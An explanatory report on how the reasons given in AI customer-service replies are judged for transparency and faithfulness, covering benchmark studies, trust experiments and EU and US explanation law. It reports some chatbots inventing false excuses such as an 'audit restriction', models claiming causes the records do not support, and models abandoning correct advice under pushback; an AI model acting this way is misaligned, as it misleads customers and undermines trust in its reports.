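# Explaining AI customer-service replies: what counts as an adequate reason for a suggested action, and how it is scored

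## What is a transparency score for a support reply?

A customer-service chatbot is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language. Many run on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Airbnb, Amazon and the bank Nubank use such systems, as Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues note in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026).

A transparency score is a number that a rater gives a customer-service chatbot's reply for how open and clear its explanation is, using a rubric, which is a set of written criteria with a scale. The suggested action is whatever the reply tells the customer to do or accept, such as sending a device in for repair, changing their plan, or waiting for a manager. The stated reason is the explanation the reply gives for that action.

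There appears to be no standard transparency score for support replies. Rubrics define transparency differently, so a score of 4 out of 5 means little unless the reader knows which rubric was used. The term was already ambiguous before it was applied to support chats. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) tabulate seven definitions, which range from telling consumers what happens to their data to publishing enough detail for others to reproduce a system's performance. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, write that no agreed definition exists and focus on what information people should get about a model, or a system built on it, so that they can understand it appropriately.

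### An invented case: the broken headset

In an invented case, a customer's headset stops working 34 days after purchase. The shop allows refunds for 30 days, and a two-year warranty covers repair. The shop has also instructed its chatbot to offer repair before any refund, but customers cannot see this instruction. The customer asks for a refund, and the chatbot suggests a repair "because the refund window has closed".

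The refund window has closed. But the hidden instruction would also have steered the bot towards repair on day 20, when the customer could still have had a refund. So the closed window may have had little or nothing to do with the suggestion. Anyone who scores the reply has to decide whether that matters and whether they can check it.

### How a support reply comes about

A reply depends on a good deal of text that the customer never sees, including the company's instructions, which the software gives the model at the start of every conversation. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test for support chatbots, includes a sample set of instructions for a bank called Rho-Bank. Under these instructions, the model must not make up policies, should search the bank's knowledge base when it needs information, and may transfer the customer to a human once the customer has asked four times. A customer who asks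 for a human twice and gets more troubleshooting tips may be getting them because of a rule they don't know about.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that handles a customer's message in stages. The software loads the saved conversation and trims it to a fixed length. A language model then sorts the message into one of seven kinds of request, rewrites it as a search query and identifies what further context the case needs. Two look-ups run in parallel. One searches the company's help articles, by keyword and by similarity of meaning, and ranks what it finds. The other reads the data fields it is allowed to access and checks them against the company's rules. The software merges the results, and a language model picks an article and one of three actions: answer, ask a clarifying question, or hand over to a human. A final stage writes the reply only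 after these choices are made.

In this design, the system chooses an action before it writes the explanation. Other designs use one model to search, decide and write. Still others add a separate model that never talks to the customer. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), this model reads the policy and the conversation and directs the chatbot's next step.

For the invented headset case the ingredients look like this:

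| Ingredient | In the invented headset case | Does the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company instructions | Offer repair before any refund | No |
| Retrieved policy text | Refunds close at 30 days; a two-year warranty covers repair | Only if the reply quotes or links to it |
| Account look-up | Purchase made 34 days ago | Only if the reply repeats it |
| The model's intermediate reasoning | Whatever the model wrote before answering | No, or only in summary |
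| Reply | Repair, "because the refund window has closed" | Yes |

Customers who use the system built by Wu and colleagues see an answer and some related questions, sometimes with a fold-out source. They don't see the rule evidence or the search scores. Similarly, according to the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, users typically see their own messages and the replies, and may not know that company instructions exist.

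Model makers accept this secrecy within limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an airline whose instructions forbid discussing current weather. Claude should assume the airline has a sensible motive, follow the instruction, and tell customers who ask that it can't discuss the subject. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model must not quietly apply an instruction in a way that would mislead the user, unless the company using the model has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a later revision in August 2026.) The headset reply looks borderline under that rule because it contains no false statement, but a customer could easily conclude from it that complaining ten days earlier would have led straight to a refund.

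### Four things people call transparency

Sometimes "transparency" just means telling customers that they are talking to an AI. Some laws require this. Anthropic says Claude should never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, and companies cannot switch this default off. This disclosure doesn't tell the headset customer anything about refunds.

In other settings, "transparency" refers to general documentation of what a system does and where it fails. Mei and colleagues point to model cards, short documents in which developers state a model's limits and intended uses. A shop could publish a page explaining that its assistant consults store policy and purchase records, but the page would apply equally to every customer and wouldn't explain any particular reply.

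Auditors, however, usually have in mind a trace, which is a record of the system's instructions, retrieved documents, look-ups and intermediate steps. Wu and colleagues' system labels each piece of evidence with the search channel, rule or scenario it came from, so a reviewer can later link the chosen action to a specific record.

The transparency score concerns the reason a reply gives a particular customer for a particular action. Other kinds of transparency are no substitute for this. The headset company could label its bot as an AI, publish careful documentation and log every step, and still send the customer a reason that had nothing to do with the suggestion.

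### Three readers of one reason

The customer has to decide from the reply alone whether to accept the repair, argue, or complain elsewhere. The reason "the refund window has closed" is useful for this because it is short and the customer can check it against the receipt.

A human support worker needs more information than the bot's reason gives. Suppose a worker takes over the headset chat. The customer will probably ask next whether the shop can make an exception for four days, and the worker can't handle that question well without knowing that the company wants repair offered first in any case. Some systems write for the worker instead. *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026) describes one that produces step-by-step guidance with up to 15 passages quoted from help articles, and a script checks that each quotation appears word for word in its source.

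An internal or external auditor checks whether the system followed its rules and the law. The headset reply is nearly useless to an auditor because it contains no sign of the instruction. A reply could list every rule and look-up, but most customers would give up on it halfway. Mei and colleagues say that such information overload, like deception, works against transparency.

*CXBench* (2026), a test for chatbots in regulated businesses, builds this split into its design. A language model plays the customer and confirms whether the details in a draft match its own private facts, but it never sees the chatbot's look-ups. A separate check after the conversation covers required disclosures and limits on what the chatbot may promise, so a chatbot can satisfy the simulated customer and still fail this check.

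One aim that Mei and colleagues list for firms that deploy AI systems is to "lead a user into some action or behavior", while users want to judge whether the system deserves their trust. An explanation can serve the firm's aim while undermining the user's. For example, a reason that ends the argument about a refund is useful to the headset shop whether or not it played any part in the bot's suggestion.

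### Comparing the reason with what happened

The actual basis of a suggested action is the inputs, rules and instructions that led the system to it, and the computation that turned them into a reply. The company's motives are not part of it. The headset company may want repairs first because they cost less or create less waste, but the bot has no access to that reason if nobody wrote it into the instructions. A trace shows what went into the model and what came out, which is much of the actual basis but not all of it. Liao and Vaughan observed in 2023 that no technique gave a complete picture of the reasoning in between.

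Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reason matches the actual basis. Mei and colleagues, drawing on a survey by Jacovi and Goldberg, call an explanation unfaithful if it does not match the decision, or if two explanations differ for similar inputs and outputs. The headset reply passes the first test, because a closed refund window fits well enough with an offer of repair. The second test requires comparing it with a reply to another customer. If someone whose headset failed on day 20 is also offered a repair, but "because your warranty covers it", the same action has a different reason, which casts doubt on at least one of the two explanations. (One could object that day 20 and day 34 are not similar inputs, since the shop's policy treats them differently.) A counterfactual test changes one fact and reruns the system to see whether the suggested action changes.

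Plausibility and groundedness are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing the stated reason sounds to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Groundedness is whether the policy text and records that the system received support the claims in the reply. The headset reply does well on both, because the 30-day limit is in the policy, the purchase date is in the record, and the explanation sounds like what a shop assistant would say. It may still be unfaithful. "Company rules say I have to offer a repair first" might be the more faithful reason, though some customers would like it less.

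A reason can also be plausible but made up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) reports a conversation with a financial-services support chatbot whose instructions stated only that the customer-record system was loading. By the twelfth turn, the customer wanted to know what was really going on. The chatbot replied that it wanted "to be transparent" and invented an "audit restriction" on the billing module as the cause. When the customer asked about the restriction later, the chatbot apologised for not being more upfront and invented another explanation, about a hand-off between two systems.

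### What the rater gets to read

A rubric breaks the rater's judgement into items. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025), for example, each item has a short title, a one-sentence description of the behaviour or error to look for, and a weight, which is negative for some items. The rater may be a person or a judge model, a language model that scores replies against the rubric.

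Judge models are not all given the same material. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), a paper on medical chatbots, includes a prompt that tells the judge to rely strictly on the content of the response. In one of their tests at Nubank, Alcobaça and colleagues gave a judge model both the conversation and the execution traces to decide whether the chatbot had transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily. Neither judge was scoring transparency, but a transparency score would depend heavily on which material the judge was given. The headset reply alone is enough to judge whether the reason is clear and sounds plausible. Checking groundedness also requires the store policy and the purchase record. The repair-first instruction appears only in the trace, which shows that the instruction was there but not that it produced the suggestion.

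## When do customers want a reason, and what does it do for them?

Many people want more than a bare answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 adults in the United States hard factual questions and answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. When Theta gave a correct answer with no explanation and no sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71% of the time. With a one-paragraph explanation, that fell to 28%. Afterwards, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation.

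Those were trivia questions, though, whereas a support customer wants something done, such as a refund. The customer may want a reason after a refusal, after an approval, or just before agreeing to something they can't undo. The most detailed evidence on these moments comes from tests with simulated customers.

### A simulated customer who asks why

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models as assistants in six fields, including customer service. The customer-service part has 132 cases, each with a written policy, pre-recorded look-up results and a correct outcome. In 71 cases the model must approve or refuse a request by rule, and in 34 it must pass the case to a manager. The rest cover customers who misremember a fact (12), identity checks (10), and requests where the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing (5).

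Every case runs three times with a neutral customer and once with each of eight customers who have a particular habit or wish. One of the eight wants to know the rule or reason behind the outcome. All eight conversations continue from the opening exchange of one neutral run.

Deng and colleagues grade each conversation twice. Fixed rules mark the case complete if the model made the right decision, did the required look-ups first, carried the decision out and ended the case as the policy requires. Separately, a judge model scores whether the model met the customer's wish, with full, half or no credit. The judge model's input includes the conversation but not the policy or the look-up results.

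The table gives averages for the 14 models with full transcripts. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna acted as both customer and judge. Deng and colleagues calculate the change case by case, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the averages shown.

| Simulated customer | Wish | Wish met (0–100) | Cases completed | Change from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | None | – | 72.5% | – |
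| Wants the reason | The rule behind the outcome | 75.3 | 65.1% | −7.5 points |
| Frustrated on refusal | A reason and a next step after a refusal | 87.9 | 72.1% | −0.5 |
| Risk-sensitive | An account of side effects | 78.5 | 68.8% | −3.8 |
| Self-doubting | A check of the facts against the record | 37.1 | 73.2% | +0.7 |

The customer who wants a reason usually gets at least part of one, but the models complete fewer cases with this customer. The drop is statistically clear for seven of the 14 models. It ranges from almost nothing for some models to 15.9 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is outside the group of 14. Each model's figure is uncertain by about six points either way because there was only one conversation per case and customer.

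With the customer who wants the reason, the models mostly still made the right decision but more often ended the conversation wrongly. The ending was the only reason for failure in 9.0% of conversations with this customer, compared with 1.3% of neutral conversations. These failures came after approvals. On 41 cases where the right outcome was approval and the policy mentioned a manager, the models handed this customer to a manager in 31.2% of conversations (179 of 574), compared with 3.8% for the neutral customer. On refusals, this customer's questions had no effect on completion.

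A likely explanation is that the policy supplies the reason for a refusal. A model that turns down a late return can cite the deadline. When it approves a request because something went wrong earlier, the record may show only that there was a mistake.

In one case that Deng and colleagues ran on all 20 models, a customer's free-returns service has disappeared from her plan. The model looks up the account, learns only that the removal was an error, and reinstates the service. In the neutral version, the customer says thank you and leaves, and 19 of the 20 models completed the case in all three runs. In the other version, she asks what rule or reason led to the removal. Seventeen models passed her to a manager and failed the case, because the policy allows that step only after a refusal. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, told her "I can't see why it happened" and, when she asked what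 "in error" meant, offered her a manager, which she accepted. The other three models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, answered her and closed the case.

It is debatable whether the 17 models did badly. Deng and colleagues consider whether these models were being careful, since the record gave no cause and only a manager could find out more. They reject this explanation because the policy closes approved cases whatever the model's motive, and because two of the three successful models answered without going beyond the record.

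Neither argument seems decisive. The first shows that the hand-off broke the policy, but Deng and colleagues wrote some of that policy themselves where the original guidelines left a rule implicit. One example they give is the offer of a manager after a refusal. The second argument is doubtful for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which told the customer that the cause was "simply an unexpected system error". The record listed the removal only as an error, which could equally mean that an employee clicked the wrong button. Muse Glimmer 30B stayed closer to the record, telling the customer that the removal was a mistake and no rule applied. Gemini 3.8 Flash added that the error happened "during an update", which nothing in the look-ups supports.

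The judge model gave Gemini 3.7 Flash full credit for meeting the customer's wish, Muse Glimmer 30B half credit, and Sonnet none. The judge had no look-up results to compare the replies against, and it gave its highest score to a reply that probably claimed more than the record supported.

The self-doubting customer wants a stated fact checked against the account. Models completed 73.2% of this customer's cases but mostly skipped the check. They met this wish in 85.7% of the scored conversations where the policy already required the check, but in only 25.7% of the others, because when the customer corrected their own story, the models accepted the correction without checking it.

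These figures don't show how many real customers want reasons. The simulated customer asked in 99.8% of conversations because its instructions describe a customer who asks. Deng and colleagues also chose these eight customers after a pilot in which each had changed completion or left with an important wish unmet, so the effects are probably larger than a random sample of customers would produce. Their audits check that the simulated customer keeps to its role and its facts, and more than nine in ten conversations passed, but this doesn't show that it behaves like a real person. For example, a real customer who has just got her free returns back might not care what "in error" means.

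### A reason before a choice that can't be undone

The travel part of PersonaChatBench tests reasons given before the outcome. The assistant searches for flights, hotels or rental cars and records one final choice for each, which it can't change afterwards. One simulated traveller wants a brief reason and a chance to respond before the assistant records a choice. Models earned an average credit of 62.1 out of 100 on this wish, while every other wish in the travel tests averaged at least 80.

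The task grade tends to reward models for not giving the traveller a reason and a chance to respond. Conversations that satisfied the traveller by doing both averaged 50.2 on the task, compared with 69.1 for the rest. This is largely because an unrecorded choice earns nothing, and 32.1% of the conversations that satisfied the traveller ended with no choice recorded. Among conversations where the assistant recorded both required choices, those that satisfied the traveller scored slightly higher (95.2 against 90.9). So pausing for a response led to fewer bookings, but there is no sign that it made the bookings worse.

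In one conversation, the traveller asked to see the cheapest suitable rental car and a brief reason why it qualified. Gemini 3.7 Flash named a Ford Explorer, said it had enough seats and the right insurance, and recorded it as the final choice in the same message. The traveller objected that they had asked to see an option, not select it, and that nobody had confirmed the car could tow. The reason was reasonably informative but came too late to help the traveller decide. On the same trip, another model, Kimi K3, listed the flight and car with their prices, asked whether to make them final, and recorded them once the traveller agreed, earning full marks on both grades.

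The invented headset customer is in a similar position just before sending the headset off for repair. A reason given then can still change what they do. For example, they might ask for an exception or check whether accepting a repair affects any later claim.

### Do reasons raise trust?

Experiments with real people mostly find that explanations raise reported trust. *Tailoring explanations in conversational recommendations* (Chen, Lin and Yi, 2025) describes three experiments with 1,429 people, using products such as cameras, smartwatches and headphones. Explaining a recommendation made it seem more transparent and easier to interpret, which raised trust.

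The explanations cited the approval of either experts or other consumers. In text chats, people choosing something for enjoyment preferred to hear about other consumers, while people choosing something practical had no clear preference. With a voice interface, the people choosing something practical were the ones who preferred to hear about other consumers. Either kind of explanation can make a recommendation feel transparent without explaining how the system picked those headphones.

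In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) report two experiments on AI recommendations in services that customers find hard to judge for themselves, such as insurance and healthcare. They varied how much detail an explanation gave and whether it appeared automatically or only when the customer asked for it. More detail left people feeling better informed and more assured, although the researchers had predicted that it would overload people and have the opposite effect. They also expected that letting people call up the explanation themselves would help, but the link between detail and understanding was weaker when people had that control. People rated their own understanding, and these ratings may not match how well they actually understood.

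The largest effects come from *Opening the black box* (Ebrahimi, Hoffmann and Schneider, 2026), which randomly assigned 417 IT specialists to one of two chatbots that gave advice on sustainable shopping. One showed its reasoning steps before the answer and the other gave only the answer. After at least three questions and three minutes of chat, participants rated the experience on seven-point scales. Those who saw the reasoning rated their own knowledge at 6.05 on average, compared with 3.68 for the others, and their intention to behave sustainably at 6.06, compared with 3.61. They also reported more trust.

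Those gaps are about 2.3 and 2.5 standard deviations. Psychologists commonly call 0.8 a large effect, so it's hard to believe that displaying some reasoning steps caused the whole difference. A follow-up by the same team is another reason for caution. They asked 128 people from an online panel to describe their experience in their own words, and found no significant difference between the two chatbots in how many people reported a generally positive experience or useful knowledge. People who saw the reasoning did praise it more often and complained less about long or confusing answers. They also complained less about technical and design problems, which is odd if the chatbots differed only in whether they displayed their reasoning.

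None of these experiments involved customers with a real complaint. Participants who chat for three minutes at a researcher's request, or who read a vignette (a short description of a situation they are asked to imagine being in), lose nothing by accepting poor advice. Higher self-reported trust also can't show whether people have become better at telling good advice from bad if all the advice in an experiment is about equally good.

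### When is the trust well placed?

Trust is well placed when people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Kim and colleagues designed their experiment to measure this, and chose their main analysis before collecting the data. Each participant answered eight questions, and Theta was right on four and wrong on four. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean an account of why the answer is correct, which need not be the reason the model gave that answer.

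| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating of the justification, right / wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 / 5.44 |

People probably agreed so often with wrong answers in the first row because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Compared with that row, people given an explanation agreed more often with both right and wrong answers. They also rated the explanation almost equally good as a justification whether the answer was right or wrong. If a rubric has readers score how good a reason sounds, the scores could easily fail to separate right answers from wrong ones too.

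Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. But the conditions were favourable, because the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Even so, participants opened at least one of them only about a quarter of the time. Participants also followed wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million.

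*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a study in which high-school graduates judged an AI's answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems were too hard for most of them, so they had little chance of checking the answers. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgment. They accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 58.0% when they saw an argument for the answer, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. Those who saw both arguments also accepted more of the right answers than those who saw no explanation.

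Giving both sides is appealing, but each version had only 25 participants, who judged four wrong answers each, so the improvement from 54.2% to 46.9% comes to about seven judgments. Palod and colleagues also claim that showing the AI's reasoning text makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their own figures don't support this well. Acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong ones was almost unchanged at 54.0%.

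The study's most relevant finding for support replies may be about helpfulness. Participants rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes in 83.0% of responses about the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards, and in 56.5% of responses about the reasoning text that the AI had produced before answering. So people felt they had learned most about the AI's thinking from a text that played no part in producing the answer.

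*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants often used the available evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Access to evidence could explain much of the difference from Palod and colleagues' results, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

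The headset customer can also use the receipt and the published policy to check whether the chatbot invented the refund window. Those documents wouldn't show the repair-first instruction, so the customer could be right to trust the claim and still be wrong about why the chatbot suggested a repair.

### When a reason costs more than it gives

A short reason takes the reader little extra time. When Theta was right and gave no sources, participants in Kim and colleagues' study spent 1.08 minutes on a question with an explanation and 1.05 minutes without one. Those explanations were all under 180 words, however, and chatbots sometimes write longer ones. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' follow-up, 24 of the 128 participants complained about long or confusing answers. In a financial-advice conversation from PersonaChatBench, a simulated client complained about the length of a reply from OpenAI's GPT-5.5,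 and the model responded with another 750 words.

If a reason could change the customer's decision, it is better to show it in the reply than to keep it behind a button. Nizette and colleagues' result suggests that detail adds less to people's sense of understanding when they have to ask for it, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants did not open the links. Keeping the explanation behind a button, as some support systems do with their sources, does suit customers who just want the repair label.

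Asking for a reason can also prolong a case that was already over. The customer whose free-returns service had been restored gained nothing practical from asking why. One model's reply promised her a manager's review within two business days. That is a lot of staff time for a question that may have no answer, though it might be worthwhile if services kept disappearing from customers' plans.

Asking an assistant to justify its advice can make the advice worse. In the finance part of PersonaChatBench, two of the simulated clients question the assistant's answer and ask for its reasons. With these clients, the assistants lost 14.9% of the credit they had already earned for their final recommendation, compared with 5.9% with four other types of client. On one question about hedging, 16 of the 17 models that had started with the answer the experts preferred withdrew it after the client objected,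 even though the client offered no new facts. GPT-6 Astra was among them, and the judge still gave it full credit for meeting the client's wishes. Support chatbots seem less prone to this, perhaps because they have a written policy to follow. In the customer-service cases, the share of wrong decisions hardly changed from one type of customer to another.

For customers, the main drawback of a reason may be that it leads them to stop asking questions too soon. Kim and colleagues found that explanations cut follow-up questions about wrong answers from 65% to 28%, a drop about as steep as the one for right answers. For example, a headset customer who is told that the refund window has closed may stop there and not ask for an exception.

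## What does the law require companies to explain?

EU law requires companies to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but in most support chats it doesn't require them to explain the AI's suggestions. Companies must give reasons for certain decisions, such as refusing someone credit or closing their account.

Most of these duties don't apply to the headset dispute, so a second invented case is useful. A bank's chatbot takes a customer's loan application and passes it to an automated scoring system, which rejects it. The chatbot then tells the customer that the bank can't offer the loan "because you did not meet our lending criteria".

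### Telling customers that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists four conditions for the chatbot disclosure duty. The product must count as an AI system, and its design must allow a genuine two-way exchange, not just data collection or automated responses. The AI must also communicate directly, without a human in between, and the other party must be a natural person.

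If all four conditions hold, customers must get a clear notice, from the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. No notice is needed if this would be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, but the Commission reads this exception narrowly.

This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A headset shop that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand is therefore a provider. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* let providers decide how to inform people.

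Under the third condition, the notice duty applies only when the AI communicates with the customer directly. It therefore doesn't cover a support system that writes for a human worker, even if the worker copies the suggested action and the stated reason from the screen.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text so that software can detect it, and those with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to do so.

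### Describing the chatbot in general

Singapore has voluntary guidelines that cover more than this. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, wrote them for chatbots that serve the public, and gives customer-service bots from Foodpanda and Singapore Airlines as examples. It recommends a "chatbot info card", which can be a web page or a pop-up, that answers four questions:

- What can the chatbot do, and what can't it do?
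- How reliable and safe is it?
- What happens to the user's data?
- How can users report a problem?

The card should give at least one concrete answer to each question. IMDA rejects "we take safety seriously" as too generic, but accepts a warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check its answers before making important decisions. Companies should link to the card when a customer first uses the chatbot, and write it at roughly a secondary-school reading level. They don't have to publish proprietary details or anything that would help an attacker.

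The headset shop might use a card to tell customers that the chatbot can't approve exceptions to the refund policy, and whom to contact instead. That could be more useful to the headset customer than the reason in the reply. But the guidelines don't cover the reasons for individual replies.

### Explaining a financial product before the sale

EU Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, for example online. Member states had to apply their national versions from 19 June 2026. Before the contract, sellers must give consumers "adequate explanations" free of charge, so that they can judge whether the product suits their needs and finances. The explanation must cover the product's main features and its specific effects on the consumer, including the consequences of missing a payment. When the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, consumers can ask for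 a human before they sign, and in justified cases afterwards.

The seller has to explain the product early enough for the customer to turn it down, but does not have to explain why the chatbot suggested it. A chatbot could describe an insurance add-on accurately but suggest it only because its instructions favour add-ons.

The directive wouldn't help the rejected loan applicant, who has no contract to assess. Where another EU law has its own rules on explanations, those rules apply instead. For loans, the main such law is the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), due to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant will be able to ask for human involvement, a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision.

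### Explaining an automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, allows companies to make purely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only in limited circumstances. Where a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

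For years it was unclear what that phrase required. The main ruling is *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, often called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which the EU's highest court, the CJEU, issued in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because she failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

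An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information, or at least a sufficient explanation of why it couldn't. The court enforcing that decision didn't know what the company had to do in practice, so it asked the CJEU.

The CJEU answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". According to the court's press release, reprinted by Lawyers Week, the description must let the person understand which of their personal data the automated decision used. A complex formula or a list of every step isn't enough because neither is concise and intelligible, according to a summary on Mondaq. The court suggested that a company could instead tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

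Companies also can't withhold an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. They must hand the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The words "actually applied" bring the ruling close to requiring faithful explanations. An explanation that only sounds right would fail if the company had applied some other procedure. Meeting this requirement is manageable for a conventional credit score, because the company can recalculate the result with a different income. It would be much harder if a bank had a language model read applications and decide on loans, because the trace wouldn't show how the model had weighed what it read.

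Customers have to ask for the information, and a company normally has a month to reply, so the explanation may come long after a support chat has ended. The right also applies only to decisions made by automated means alone, but a bank can't necessarily avoid it by having an employee sign off. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a decision might still count as automated if a support worker accepts nearly everything a system suggests.

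### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that humans make with an AI's help. Under the European Commission's *Article 86* text, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

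The list of high-risk AI systems includes those that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, but not refund chatbots. A rejected loan applicant could therefore ask what part the scoring system played and what the main reasons for the decision were.

It's less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the core rules for listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, including the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no change to it. One could argue that it has applied since August 2026, because it refers directly to the list of systems, which already exists.

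The amended Article 111 suggests otherwise. Where a high-risk system was already on the market before the new date, the Act applies to the companies using it only if the system's design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every credit-scoring system in use today is in that position. So the bank's customer probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and perhaps not even then if the bank keeps its old system. (Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring their systems into line.)

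It is also unclear how much Article 86 adds. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and before the Act was adopted, a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, questioned its value if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation. Article 86 adds most clearly to the rules on decisions in which a human plays a real part, since Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover these. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right and argues that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. On that view, a general explanation of the AI's role isn't enough if it leaves the customer with nothing to dispute.

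### Removing a listing or closing an account

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, has the most detailed list of what a reason must include. It covers hosting services, which store what their users post, such as marketplaces and social networks. A service must give a reason when it removes or demotes a post, stops payments, or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms.

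In the statement of reasons, the service must say what it has done and for how long, what facts it relied on, and whether it used automated means. It must also name the law or contract term in question, explain why the content breaks it, and describe how to appeal. The service must provide the statement by the time the restriction takes effect, even if the user doesn't ask for it.

A seller whose listing has disappeared will probably ask the support chatbot why. By then an official reason should exist. If the chatbot can't look it up and instead guesses from the general terms, the seller may receive two different reasons for one decision and prepare an appeal against the wrong one.

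### Refusing credit in the United States

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for turning down credit applications. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Regulation B does not accept two common evasions, that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or that they didn't reach a qualifying score. "You did not meet our lending criteria" is almost exactly the first of these. Under the official commentary, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

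The commentary requires less detail. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying it was too short. An applicant could therefore receive a faithful reason and still not know what to change. Explaining how different data would have affected the result, as the CJEU suggested, would help more.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two guidance documents. The 2022 document states that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the 2023 document, the agency warns lenders against picking the nearest item from the regulation's sample list of reasons. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

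In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Anyone citing the two AI documents should first check their current status. Even if they were withdrawn, lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, and neither exempts decisions made with AI.

### When the reply is wrong

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a case about accuracy and liability, although it often comes up in discussions of chatbot transparency. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page on the airline's website stating that customers couldn't claim the reduction after travelling. When Moffatt applied, Air Canada refused.

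The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this and found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link didn't excuse the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why customers should double-check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal didn't require Air Canada to explain how the chatbot had produced the answer, and even a good explanation of the wrong rule would have left the airline just as liable.

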